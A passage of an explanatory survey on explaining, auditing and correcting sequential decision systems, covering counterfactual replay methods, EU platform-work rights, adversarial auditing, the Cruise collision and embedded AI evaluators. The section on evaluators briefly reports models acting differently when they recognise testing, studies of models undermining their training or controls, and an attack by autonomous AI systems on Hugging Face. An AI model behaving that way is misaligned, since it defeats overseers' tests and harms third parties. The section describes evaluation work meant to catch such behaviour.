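| Surge | 0.3 | 4 | 20 | Saved 16 |

The cut was needless in hindsight on 70 percent of evenings, but its average saving is $0.3\times16-0.7\times4=2$, the same advantage that the controller calculated in advance. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, likewise note that actions can look suboptimal in retrospect even if an optimal policy picked them. A resident who points to one quiet evening as proof of a mistake is using information that nobody had at three o'clock.

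A long run of quiet evenings is much better evidence. Cutting is worthwhile only if the surge probability is above 0.2, so fewer than 80 percent of cuts should turn out to be needless. If quiet evenings followed 90 of 100 cuts, the operator's estimate of 0.3 would almost certainly be too high, and the controller should probably have been draining the battery.

The complaint about A doesn't depend on luck, because on each of these evenings cutting A would have spared B a loss of 4 without raising the total cost.

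### Replaying a record with different actions

In the power example, one afternoon's decision does not affect the next afternoon. In a course of medical treatment, a different decision in week three would change the patient's condition in week four, and therefore the effects of later decisions. Tsirtsis and colleagues developed a method for this case that takes a record of one trajectory and finds a better sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most $k$ places. They designed it for the people who took the actions, such as a doctor reviewing a treatment that failed.

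The method needs a structural causal model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and a noise term $U_t$, which stands for everything due to chance:

$$S_{t+1}=g(S_t,A_t,U_t)$$

The record of an episode contains the states and actions but not the noise, though it rules out any noise that would have led to a different next state. An analyst can therefore infer what the noise may have been, hold it fixed, and replay the episode with a different action.

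The function $g$ that Tsirtsis and colleagues use is the Gumbel-Max model:

$$S_{t+1}=\arg\max_{s}\ \bigl\{\log P(s\mid S_t,A_t)+U_{t,s}\bigr\}$$

Each possible next state gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. Using the Gumbel distribution ensures that each state occurs with exactly its given probability.

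Suppose a patient got worse but could have improved or stayed the same. The random number for "worse" was then probably high compared with those for the other two outcomes. The analyst draws many sets of random numbers that fit what happened (1,000 in the experiments), uses each set to simulate the same alternative treatment, and counts how often the patient improves. The simulated outcome can change from "worse" to "improved" only if the alternative treatment raises the chance of improvement relative to the chance of getting worse, a property called counterfactual stability.

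Dynamic programming then finds the best changes. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the highest expected reward over the last $r$ steps, starting in state $s$ with at most $c$ changes left. At each step, the program either keeps the recorded action $a_t$ or uses up one change:

$$h(s,r,c)=\max\Bigl\{R(s,a_t)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_t(s'\mid s,a_t)\,h(s',r-1,c),\ \max_{a\neq a_t}\Bigl[R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\tilde P_t(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s',r-1,c-1)\Bigr]\Bigr\}$$

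Here $\tilde P_t$ is the probability of each next state in the replay. The program works backwards from the last step, and when no changes are left it has to keep the recorded actions. With $n$ states, $m$ actions and $T$ steps, the running time is proportional to $n^2mTk$, which is manageable if there are few states. The result is a policy rather than a single sequence because the record doesn't fully determine the chance events, so different draws of the random numbers can lead to different recommended actions.

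Suppose the power controller's record covers ten hot afternoons, with ten cuts to B, three surges, and a battery that is full again each afternoon. The total cost is 40. If the replay keeps each evening as it was and allows one change, it drains the battery instead of cutting B before a quiet evening, which lowers the cost to 36. Seven changes lower it to 12, and further changes would not help.

The method picks out exactly the seven quiet evenings, which no controller could have identified beforehand. Even an optimal policy will usually look improvable after the fact, so a positive improvement is not evidence of a bad policy. Because the method maximises total reward, it does not favour cutting A over cutting B. To represent the residents' complaint, an analyst would have to score the replays by B's losses alone. Five changes would then reduce B's loss from 40 to 20.

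### Results from therapy and intensive care

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the method on data from a clinical trial of treatments for depression. They included 73 patients who had attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was one of five severity levels, taken from a questionnaire the patient filled in at each session. The action was the theme the therapist chose from a list of 11, and the reward was higher when symptoms were milder.

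Changing up to three sessions would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3 percent for only one patient in five. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. The model may also have been too coarse to tell the themes apart. The researchers estimated its transition probabilities for 55 combinations of severity and theme from at most 1,460 sessions.

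For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5 percent. The recommended changes were concentrated in three sessions, the first of which came when the patient began to get worse after a partial recovery. The method suggested replacing some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which works on patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which encourages patients to do more. A psychologist from the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her opinion makes the recommendation plausible, but its effect on that patient cannot be tested because the original sessions have already taken place.

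Many conditions don't fit into five levels, so *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the approach to continuous measurements such as blood pressure. The dynamic programme saves time by reusing one stored value for all action sequences that reach the same state, but with continuous measurements almost every sequence reaches a different state. The paper proves that the problem is NP-hard by showing that any method for solving it could also decide whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

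A* search makes finding the best sequence practical by exploring the most promising partial sequences first. It ranks them by the reward collected so far plus an optimistic estimate of what the remaining steps could add. Because this estimate is never too low, the search cannot overlook the best sequence. Computing the estimate requires assuming that two patients with similar measurements, the same treatment and the same luck will still be similar a few hours later. For a patient with 12 decisions and three permitted changes, there are more than 3 million possible sequences. The search did about as much work as an exhaustive search of 7,355 sequences.

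Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez applied the search to 15,992 patients with sepsis, whose doctors had adjusted fluids and vasopressors every four hours. They measured outcomes by adding up a standard organ failure score over time. Changing three doses would have improved the median patient's total by 5 percent. For 176 patients, about 1 percent, the improvement would have been at least 15 percent. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez recommend that experts look at those cases more closely.

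Using the method to narrow thousands of records down to a few worth reading is sensible, because no one has to trust its conclusions. Those conclusions depend on the records containing everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked sicker than their measurements suggested, the model would associate high doses with bad outcomes and might count doses that helped as mistakes.

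### Why data alone cannot settle the question

Even with perfect records, nobody can observe the same evening both with and without a power cut. Suppose that surges follow 30 percent of cuts and 30 percent of decisions to drain the battery, and that an operator has confirmed both figures over thousands of randomly chosen afternoons. Two different situations would produce these figures. In the first, only the weather causes surges. In the second, people's reactions also matter. Sometimes residents who lost power catch up on their chores and cause a surge that would not otherwise have happened, and equally often a surge happens only if there was no cut.

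| In every ten evenings | Weather world | Reaction world |
|---|---|---|
| Surge after either action | 3 | 0 |
| Surge only after a cut | 0 | 3 |
| Surge only after draining | 0 | 3 |
| No surge after either action | 7 | 4 |
| Surge rate after a cut | 30% | 30% |
| Surge rate after draining | 30% | 30% |
| Quiet evenings after a cut that would have had a surge after draining | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

When a quiet evening followed a cut, draining instead would have cost nothing in the weather world, so the cut was needless. In the reaction world, draining would have cost $20\times\tfrac{3}{7}$, or about 8.6 on average, which is more than the cut cost. The operator cannot determine which world this is from any amount of data on how often surges follow each action. In both worlds, 70 percent of cuts were needless, because draining would have led to a surge on only three evenings in ten. In the weather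 world, these were the seven cuts before quiet evenings, while in the reaction world they were the three before surges and four of the seven before quiet evenings.

The Gumbel-Max model gives a single answer, but in this example the answer depends on how the analyst describes the states. If the next state is either "surge" or "no surge", the same random numbers apply to both actions, so a quiet evening stays quiet in the replay. If the state also includes the battery level, "quiet with a full battery" and "quiet with an empty battery" are different states with separate random numbers. The record then contains no information about evenings with an empty battery, so a surge keeps its ordinary probability of 0.3, draining the battery would have cost 6 on average, and every cut looks justified. To hold the weather fixed, the analyst has to include it in the model as a separate variable.

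Continuous measurements have the same problem. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez cite a proof that, for a broad class of causal models, two models can fit an infinite amount of data equally well and still imply different counterfactual outcomes. They avoid this problem by giving each vital sign its own noise term, which is a further assumption about how patients respond.

### Computing a range of answers

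Instead of choosing one causal model, an analyst can compute the range of answers that all compatible models allow. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derived formulas that make this fast. The simplest applies when the alternative action leads to entirely different states from the recorded one. If $q$ was the probability of what actually happened, and $p$ is the ordinary probability of some outcome after the alternative action, the probability of that outcome in the replay lies between

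$$\max\Bigl(0,\frac{p+q-1}{q}\Bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\min\Bigl(1,\frac{p}{q}\Bigr)$$

For a quiet evening after a cut, $q=0.7$ and $p=0.3$, so the probability of a surge after draining lies between 0 and 0.43. The expected cost of draining is between 0 and 8.6. The cut cost 4, which is within that range, so these figures don't show whether it was needless.

Ranges like this quickly become useless over many steps, so Lally and colleagues narrow them with two assumptions, counterfactual stability and monotonicity, where the possible outcomes overlap. Monotonicity means that an outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the replay than it ordinarily is, and that a possible outcome that didn't occur can't become more likely. The Gumbel-Max model can break monotonicity. In a small example, it raised the probability of an outcome that hadn't occurred from 0.6 to 0.65. The range for that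 outcome was 0 to 1 with no assumptions, and exactly 0.6 with both. Experts can drop either assumption if it doesn't suit the problem.

Lally and colleagues then choose the actions with the best worst case across the range. In a simulated sepsis task, their choices had an average worst-case value of 1,660, compared with −85 for choices based on the Gumbel-Max model. Their method should do better on this measure because it optimises the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on the choice of causal model. The method's caution can also limit the changes it suggests. In a very unpredictable grid world, it sometimes kept to the recorded actions because it could not guarantee that any others would have been better.

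The 2025 method assumes that the transition probabilities are known exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in estimating them. They tested the ranges in a simulated grid world by estimating how well a better policy, whose true value was 333, would have done.

| Simulated runs used to learn the model | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
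|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities known | 249 | 387 |

More data reduced the width of the range from 215 points to 148. With exact probabilities, the range was still 138 points wide, entirely because the causal model was unknown.

The same method finds the fewest action changes that would have reached a given target in the worst case. The Gumbel-Max model often underestimated this number. The number also depends on the target. In one recorded run, a robot ended up in a fire. Changing one action kept it out of the fire in most replays but never got it to its goal, while changing two got it there in over 60 percent of replays. Someone who claims that a single different decision would have prevented a failure therefore has to say what outcome they are comparing it with.

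### What drivers can demand under European law

These methods help whoever holds the records and the model, which is usually the operator. Affected people may need a legal right to get any answer. Ride-hailing drivers are a good test case because they work under a sequential system. Each ride the dispatch software offers a driver influences where that driver will be half an hour later, and therefore which rides come next. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), and companies such as Uber use algorithms to hire and fire workers, assign tasks and set pay.

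Drivers first turned to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people contest decisions that software makes alone if these have legal or similarly significant effects. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in favour of drivers who had sued Uber and Ola for information about such decisions. The court counted assigning rides, setting fares and blocking accounts as decisions of this kind.

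In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. It held that a company can't meet its duty to explain just by handing over a complex formula. The company could instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to the recourse that Ustun and colleagues describe, and both concern a single decision.

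The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives people who work through apps more specific rights:

- They can find out which kinds of decision the software makes, the main factors it uses, how much weight each has, and how their own behaviour influences the result.
- They can get a spoken or written explanation of "any decision" that the software takes or supports, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to do so.
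- They must receive written reasons if the platform suspends their account or refuses to pay them.

The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for a review of a decision, according to a summary by Equinet (2024), the European network of equality bodies.

Most drivers can't yet use these rights, because a directive takes effect through national laws, and all but four EU countries missed the deadline for those laws, 2 December 2026. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reported this the next day. The four are probably Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which appear as keywords on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

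### From one decision to a series

The directive's definition of an automated decision includes access to work and the pricing of individual jobs, so a driver can ask about a single ride. But suppose two drivers usually wait at the same rank, and the software breaks every tie in favour of the older account. Each time, the newer driver could receive a true explanation that both cars were equally close. Like the residents of B, that driver would earn much less over a thousand rides despite receiving an explanation for each one.

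To ask about a decision, the driver also has to know it was made. Drivers can't see on their screens that an offer went to someone else. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers on Taskrabbit and Upwork who remain available for months while invitations gradually stop. She asks whether workers and regulators will be able to see such decisions clearly enough to challenge them.

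The legal threshold may be another obstacle. The directive covers systems whose decisions "significantly affect" workers, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission says the right to human review applies to significant decisions. A platform could argue that one missed ride isn't significant, even if a thousand missed rides would leave a driver unable to earn a living.

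Other parts of the directive come closer to covering a series of decisions. Platforms must disclose how a worker's behaviour influences decisions, which should include, for example, the fact that refusing rides leads to fewer offers later. At least every two years, a platform must also evaluate how individual decisions have affected workers, including their equal treatment, and share the results with workers' representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. The evaluation could expose the biased tie-break, although the platform carries it out itself.

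Workers can also take the data their work has generated with them, including their ratings. This gives each driver part of a trajectory, and drivers who pool their data could compare who received which offers. They would still lack the dispatch model needed to calculate what a different series of assignments would have earned them. The directive's rules on transparency and explanation don't require platforms to make that calculation.

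The residents of B would probably get nothing from either law, because they don't work for the power company and the controller makes decisions about a neighbourhood without using anyone's personal data. Nashed and colleagues observe that sequential systems often escape the notice of the public and regulators because they tend not to make decisions directly about individuals.

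## Auditing and cross-examining a sequential system

The residents of B may have no legal right to an explanation, but someone other than the operator could still audit the controller on their behalf. An auditor can examine hundreds of decisions together and ask what the controller would do in situations that haven't arisen. Nashed and colleagues thought an audit might reveal, for example, that a power controller interrupts service more often in neighbourhoods with a particular demographic. In 2023 they knew of no research on how to audit a sequential system in this way. They also listed the application of courtroom cross-examination to these systems as an open question.

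### Questioning software like a witness

Defendants in US criminal trials have a constitutional right to cross-examine the witnesses against them. Courts and scholars disagree about whether this right extends to software whose output the prosecution uses as evidence. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for defence lawyers to question such software. Its main example is software that analyses mixed DNA samples from crime scenes. The software compares how probable the sample would be if the suspect had contributed to it and if a random person had. In a 2016 case, two leading programs led to different conclusions about the same sample.

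High average accuracy doesn't show that a program is right about a defendant's unusual sample. A program could be right about 99 percent of DNA mixtures and always wrong about the rest, which might include the defendant's. Published validation studies don't settle this, because the researchers choose the test cases, which may not resemble the defendant's. The researchers may also have a stake in the result. The chief executive of the company that makes a program called TrueAllele co-authored seven of eight validation studies of it.

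Abebe and colleagues therefore let the defence choose the test cases and the standard for passing. If $A$ is the software and $F$ is the defence's family of test distributions, the software passes only if

$$\text{check}(A,Q)=\text{Pass}\quad\text{for every } Q\in F$$

For a sample with DNA from two people, one distribution might be two-person samples with a similar amount of DNA, and another might be two-person samples analysed on the same make of equipment. Software that fails on either distribution fails the whole test. The rules of evidence stop the defence from choosing irrelevant cases. The software also fails if there are too few relevant examples to measure its performance with confidence, so a lack of evidence counts against the side that relies on the software.

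Much of this carries over to a sequential system. The people affected would have a right to question the system directly, vary the conditions and search for failures. A test case would consist of a starting situation and the chance events that follow, and the output would be a whole trajectory. The residents of B might choose hot afternoons, the second week of a heat wave, and days after B has already lost power. They might check that neither neighbourhood gets more than 60 percent of the cuts.

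Correct answers to test the controller against are harder to get. Researchers can test a DNA program on mixtures whose contributors they know, and Abebe and colleagues suggest pooling the data from existing studies. But nobody has a record of the right action for each afternoon, and the controller's own records contain only the consequences of what it did.

Abebe and colleagues also warn that reading source code can uncover programming mistakes but reveals little about how often a program is wrong. The code would also show the residents of B the tie-breaking rule, but not whether 0.3 is the right surge probability.

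### What an auditor needs

To test a classifier for bias, a researcher needs the model, suitable data and a computer. But according to Nashed and colleagues, an auditor of a sequential system usually needs the physical machine, its policy, and the software that connects them. This software works out the current state from sensor data and turns the chosen actions into commands. For a self-driving car, the auditor would need the car and everything that runs on it. Outsiders have audited commercial image-cropping algorithms without the owners' help, but Nashed and colleagues think a similar audit of a sequential system would be difficult or impossible.

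An auditor who sees only the policy could miss a serious fault. Suppose the battery gauge reads full when the battery is half empty. The controller's policy for a full battery may be perfect, but the controller is applying it in the wrong state.

Other faults appear only after deployment. An optimal policy is optimal for its model, so testing it against the same model won't reveal that the model is wrong. If a resident of B depends on a ventilator at home and the model has no variable for this, simulations using that model won't show the harm. Nashed and colleagues conclude that deployment is the only way to understand harmful outcomes systematically, though it is expensive, slow and often unsafe.

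Sequential systems do have one advantage for auditors: they can observe the reward that follows each action, whereas predictive systems generally get no feedback on whether their predictions were correct. Nashed and colleagues call the ability to examine performance over time a powerful benefit. But the reward includes only what the designers chose to measure. The controller's log would show the expected loss of 4 after each cut.

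### Querying chosen states

The simplest test is to give the policy a situation and see which action it picks. Nashed and colleagues describe spot checks at states where the system has to balance competing rewards, such as the hot afternoon. These checks take little effort but cover very few of the possible states. In their full version of the power plant, a state includes the price and, for each neighbourhood, its demand and whether the plant is meeting it. With twenty neighbourhoods, three prices and only three levels of demand, there are about 11 quadrillion states. Checking them all at a million per second would take nearly 350 years.

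Auditors can learn more from each query by asking in pairs. Suppose neighbourhood A's demand is 52 units and neighbourhood B's is 48, and cutting power to either would free enough. The auditor queries the controller, then swaps the two figures, leaves everything else the same, and queries it again. A controller that chose only by demand would switch neighbourhoods, so if this one cuts B both times, the two queries show that it treats the neighbourhoods differently.

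### The probability of a bad outcome

A more methodical approach is to calculate how likely the policy is to reach a bad state. If $p_k(s)$ is the probability of reaching one within $k$ steps from state $s$, then $p_k(s)=1$ for every bad state. For every other state, $p_0(s)=0$ and

$$p_k(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,\pi(s),s')\,p_{k-1}(s')$$

Nashed and colleagues suggest, for example, computing the probability that a given neighbourhood loses power during the next year, using a calculation similar to the Bellman equation without the rewards. They warn that listing every bad state is hard and that people have poor intuitions about probabilities.

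The choice of bad state can hide what the auditor is looking for. Over ten hot afternoons, the controller's fixed tie-break is certain to cut B at least once. A coin toss would do so with a probability of 99.9 percent, so the two rules look almost identical on this measure. But the probability that B gets all ten cuts is 100 percent under the fixed rule and about 0.1 percent under the coin toss. To calculate the probability of ten cuts, the auditor has to add to the state a count of past cuts, which the controller doesn't keep.

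### Simulating other possible worlds

If the auditor has a simulator, it can run the policy many times to see how much the results vary. Nashed and colleagues consider it more principled to repeat the test under several transition functions, because the original one may be wrong. For the hot afternoon, the expected costs would be:

| True surge probability | Cost of cutting | Cost of draining | Better choice |
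|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | Drain |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.3 | 4 | 6 | Cut |
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | Cut |

Cutting has a cost of 4 in every run and every world, so it would get a perfect score on a reliability test even where draining is better. The auditor also has to calculate the cost separately for each neighbourhood to see who bears it.

Planners can also allow for an uncertain model in advance by using a robust MDP. Suppose the operator knows only that the surge probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 and wants to guard against the worst case. The controller will then cut power, because draining the battery could lead to a loss of 8. The operator's uncertainty makes the policy more cautious overall but leaves B worse off.

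These tests also cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include. For example, trying different values for a fixed surge probability doesn't account for surges that the power cuts themselves cause.

### Searching for failures

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once. A quicker method is to give a search program control of the chance events and have it look for trouble. The program treats this as a sequential problem of its own, in which its "actions" are disturbances such as heat, demand or sensor errors. It looks for the most probable series of disturbances $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that ends in a failure:

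$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{such that the run ends in a failure}$$

Adaptive stress testing works in roughly this way, and engineers have used it to test aircraft collision-avoidance software by looking for near misses. Without the probabilities, the search would tend to return coincidences too unlikely to need fixing.

Suppose the auditor defines a failure as five days in a row on which B loses power. If each day has a 0.2 probability of a hot afternoon, independently of other days, five in a row have a probability of 0.00032. There is also a 0.001 probability that the demand sensor gets stuck on the first day and makes every afternoon look hot. The stuck sensor is the more likely cause, so the search should return it first, even though an auditor thinking about heat waves might never have considered it.

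A search that finds a failure doesn't show how often failures happen, and a search that finds none may only have been too short. A failure found in a simulator may also come from a fault in the simulator, so somebody has to check whether the real system would behave the same way.

### Structured review by people

People can also look for faults by watching recorded runs. The US Army developed the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training exercises by comparing what should have happened with what did. Dodge (2022) describes a version for AI systems in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*. Reviewers first learn the rules and the system's objectives. They then go through its decisions in order and answer the same questions about what happened, why it happened and how to do better.

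In an experiment with ten known bugs, some participants used this process and others looked for problems without it:

| Average per participant | With structured review | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Participants who used the structured review reported about twice as many problems and found nearly three times as many bugs. Their reports were also more accurate, so they weren't just reporting everything that looked odd. All three differences were statistically significant.

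Even with the process, the average participant missed more than seven of the ten bugs, and more than four in five reports were false alarms. If reviewers missed bugs independently, a team of five would find about 73 percent of the bugs. A real team would probably do worse, because some bugs are hard for everyone to find.

Measuring how many faults reviewers miss requires knowing what the faults are. Dodge created "mutant" agents by altering an agent in controlled ways, then tested whether people could tell which versions were better. An auditor could test an audit in the same way, for example by adding a biased tie-break to a copy of a controller and checking whether the reviewers notice it.

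### Estimating a new policy from old logs

An auditor may want to know how a different policy would have performed without having to run it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from logs of the old policy. Importance sampling, a standard method, gives more weight to records whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. With $n$ records of $T$ steps each, the estimated return is

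$$\hat V(\pi_{\text{new}})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)G^i$$

where $G^i$ is the total reward in record $i$, and $\pi_{\text{log}}$ is the policy that produced the logs. Suppose a controller had tossed a coin on 1,000 hot afternoons to choose between cutting B and draining the battery. To evaluate a policy of always draining, the auditor gives each afternoon with draining a weight of 2 and each afternoon with a cut a weight of 0. About 500 afternoons count double, and the estimated cost comes out close to the true figure of 6.

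Importance weighting works well for one step but becomes unreliable over many, because the weights multiply. If the logged behaviour matches a new policy half the time at each step, the chance that a 20-step record matches throughout is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. With 100,000 records, there is a 91 percent chance that none of them match, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one matches, the estimate is more than ten times that record's return. The formula is correct on average over many hypothetical sets of logs, but that doesn't make it accurate for the one set the auditor has.

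One common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate within a sensible range, but if only one record matches, the estimate is just the outcome of that record. Other methods fill the gaps with a learned model of the system, so the answer again depends on the model. Breaking records into shorter pieces helps if the pieces are independent. In the example, the battery is full again on each hot afternoon, so ten afternoons can count as ten one-step records.

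A more basic gap in the controller's own logs is that they contain no hot afternoon on which it cut A or drained the battery, because it always cuts B. Reweighting cannot make up for these missing cases. If the operator had broken ties with a coin toss, about half the records would show cuts to A, and an auditor could have evaluated any rule for choosing between the two neighbourhoods. Random tie-breaking would also be fairer to B.

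When logs record human decisions, researchers also have to estimate the probabilities that importance sampling requires. Hospitals, for example, don't record how likely a doctor was to choose each dose for a given patient. The developers of the AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis, had to evaluate it on such records. Signs of illness that nobody wrote down can bias the result here too, however many records there are.

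### Adding up who bears the cost

From a list of outages and the cost of each one, an auditor can calculate the cost to neighbourhood $g$ over a period, $C_g=\sum_t c_g(s_t,a_t)$, which is the sum of its losses. For ten hot afternoons:

| Rule | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Alternate between A and B | 20 | 20 | 40 |

An audit that checked each decision separately would approve all ten cuts. But alternating would cost no more in total, so the operator can't defend the pattern as necessary for efficiency.

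An auditor also has to consider whether B was just unlucky. If the controller decided each cut by tossing a coin, B would lose the first three tosses one time in eight, so three cuts would prove little. B would lose all ten only one time in 1,024.

The comparison is less clear-cut when the options are not tied. If cutting A cost 5 instead of 4, the controller would have a reason to cut B each time. Alternating would then cost A 25 and B 20, a total of 45 instead of 40. An auditor can report this increase of 5, but other people have to decide whether sharing the cuts is worth it.

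### The Cruise collision

All of this assumes that the records are complete. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor crash. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. An auditor who checked the policy's response to a side impact would probably have found nothing wrong, because the fault was in the software that classified the situation for the policy.

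Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that staff had meant to play the full video in their meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out. The department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. In 2024, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

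A video that ended when the car first stopped would have been genuine, and would have shown the car braking for a person whom another driver had knocked into its path. The car made its serious mistake a few seconds later in the same trajectory. The regulators could not have found that mistake by studying the shorter clip, and Cruise held the rest of the recording.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

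Auditors of language-model agents depend on company records in the same way. Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) that this is too late, because a model may cause harm while a company is using it internally. It gave the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which the problem arose long before the final version existed. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and can then answer differently, which weakens cross-examination.

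One response is to place evaluators inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". The company explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine this information and share their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

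These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to rely on METR's account of how that evidence supports its conclusions. METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

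OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as offering model versions, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company, while Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week project and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

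| Evaluator and company | What they examine | Restrictions on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own training or controls, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to use what employees say |
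| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to auditing a policy over time. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including recorded trajectories and versions of the model from different stages of training. It will choose its own priorities within the access OpenAI agrees to. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

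Critics of OpenAI's programme object most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo Research's evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also criticised the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

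The Cruise case supports Von Arx's point, because the company's employees knew about the dragging when some regulators did not. Under Apollo Research's terms, an evaluator who heard about something similar from an employee would have to find independent evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not report what the employee had said. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

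Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators broader access than OpenAI's, but both companies decide what the public sees. Funding is also unsettled. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, though it covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find.

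## Correcting a system by human feedback and intervention

An audit may show that B loses power every time, but somebody still has to change the controller. The operator could correct it in several ways, and the controller could make a wrong inference from any of them.

| What the operator supplies | What the system can learn | What it may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration: runs the plant for a week | Which actions a person takes in those situations | Anything that varied from day to day doesn't matter |
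| A takeover: seizes the controls for an hour | Something was going wrong, and here is one way to continue | The last action before the takeover was the mistake, or the operator's own actions were the best available |
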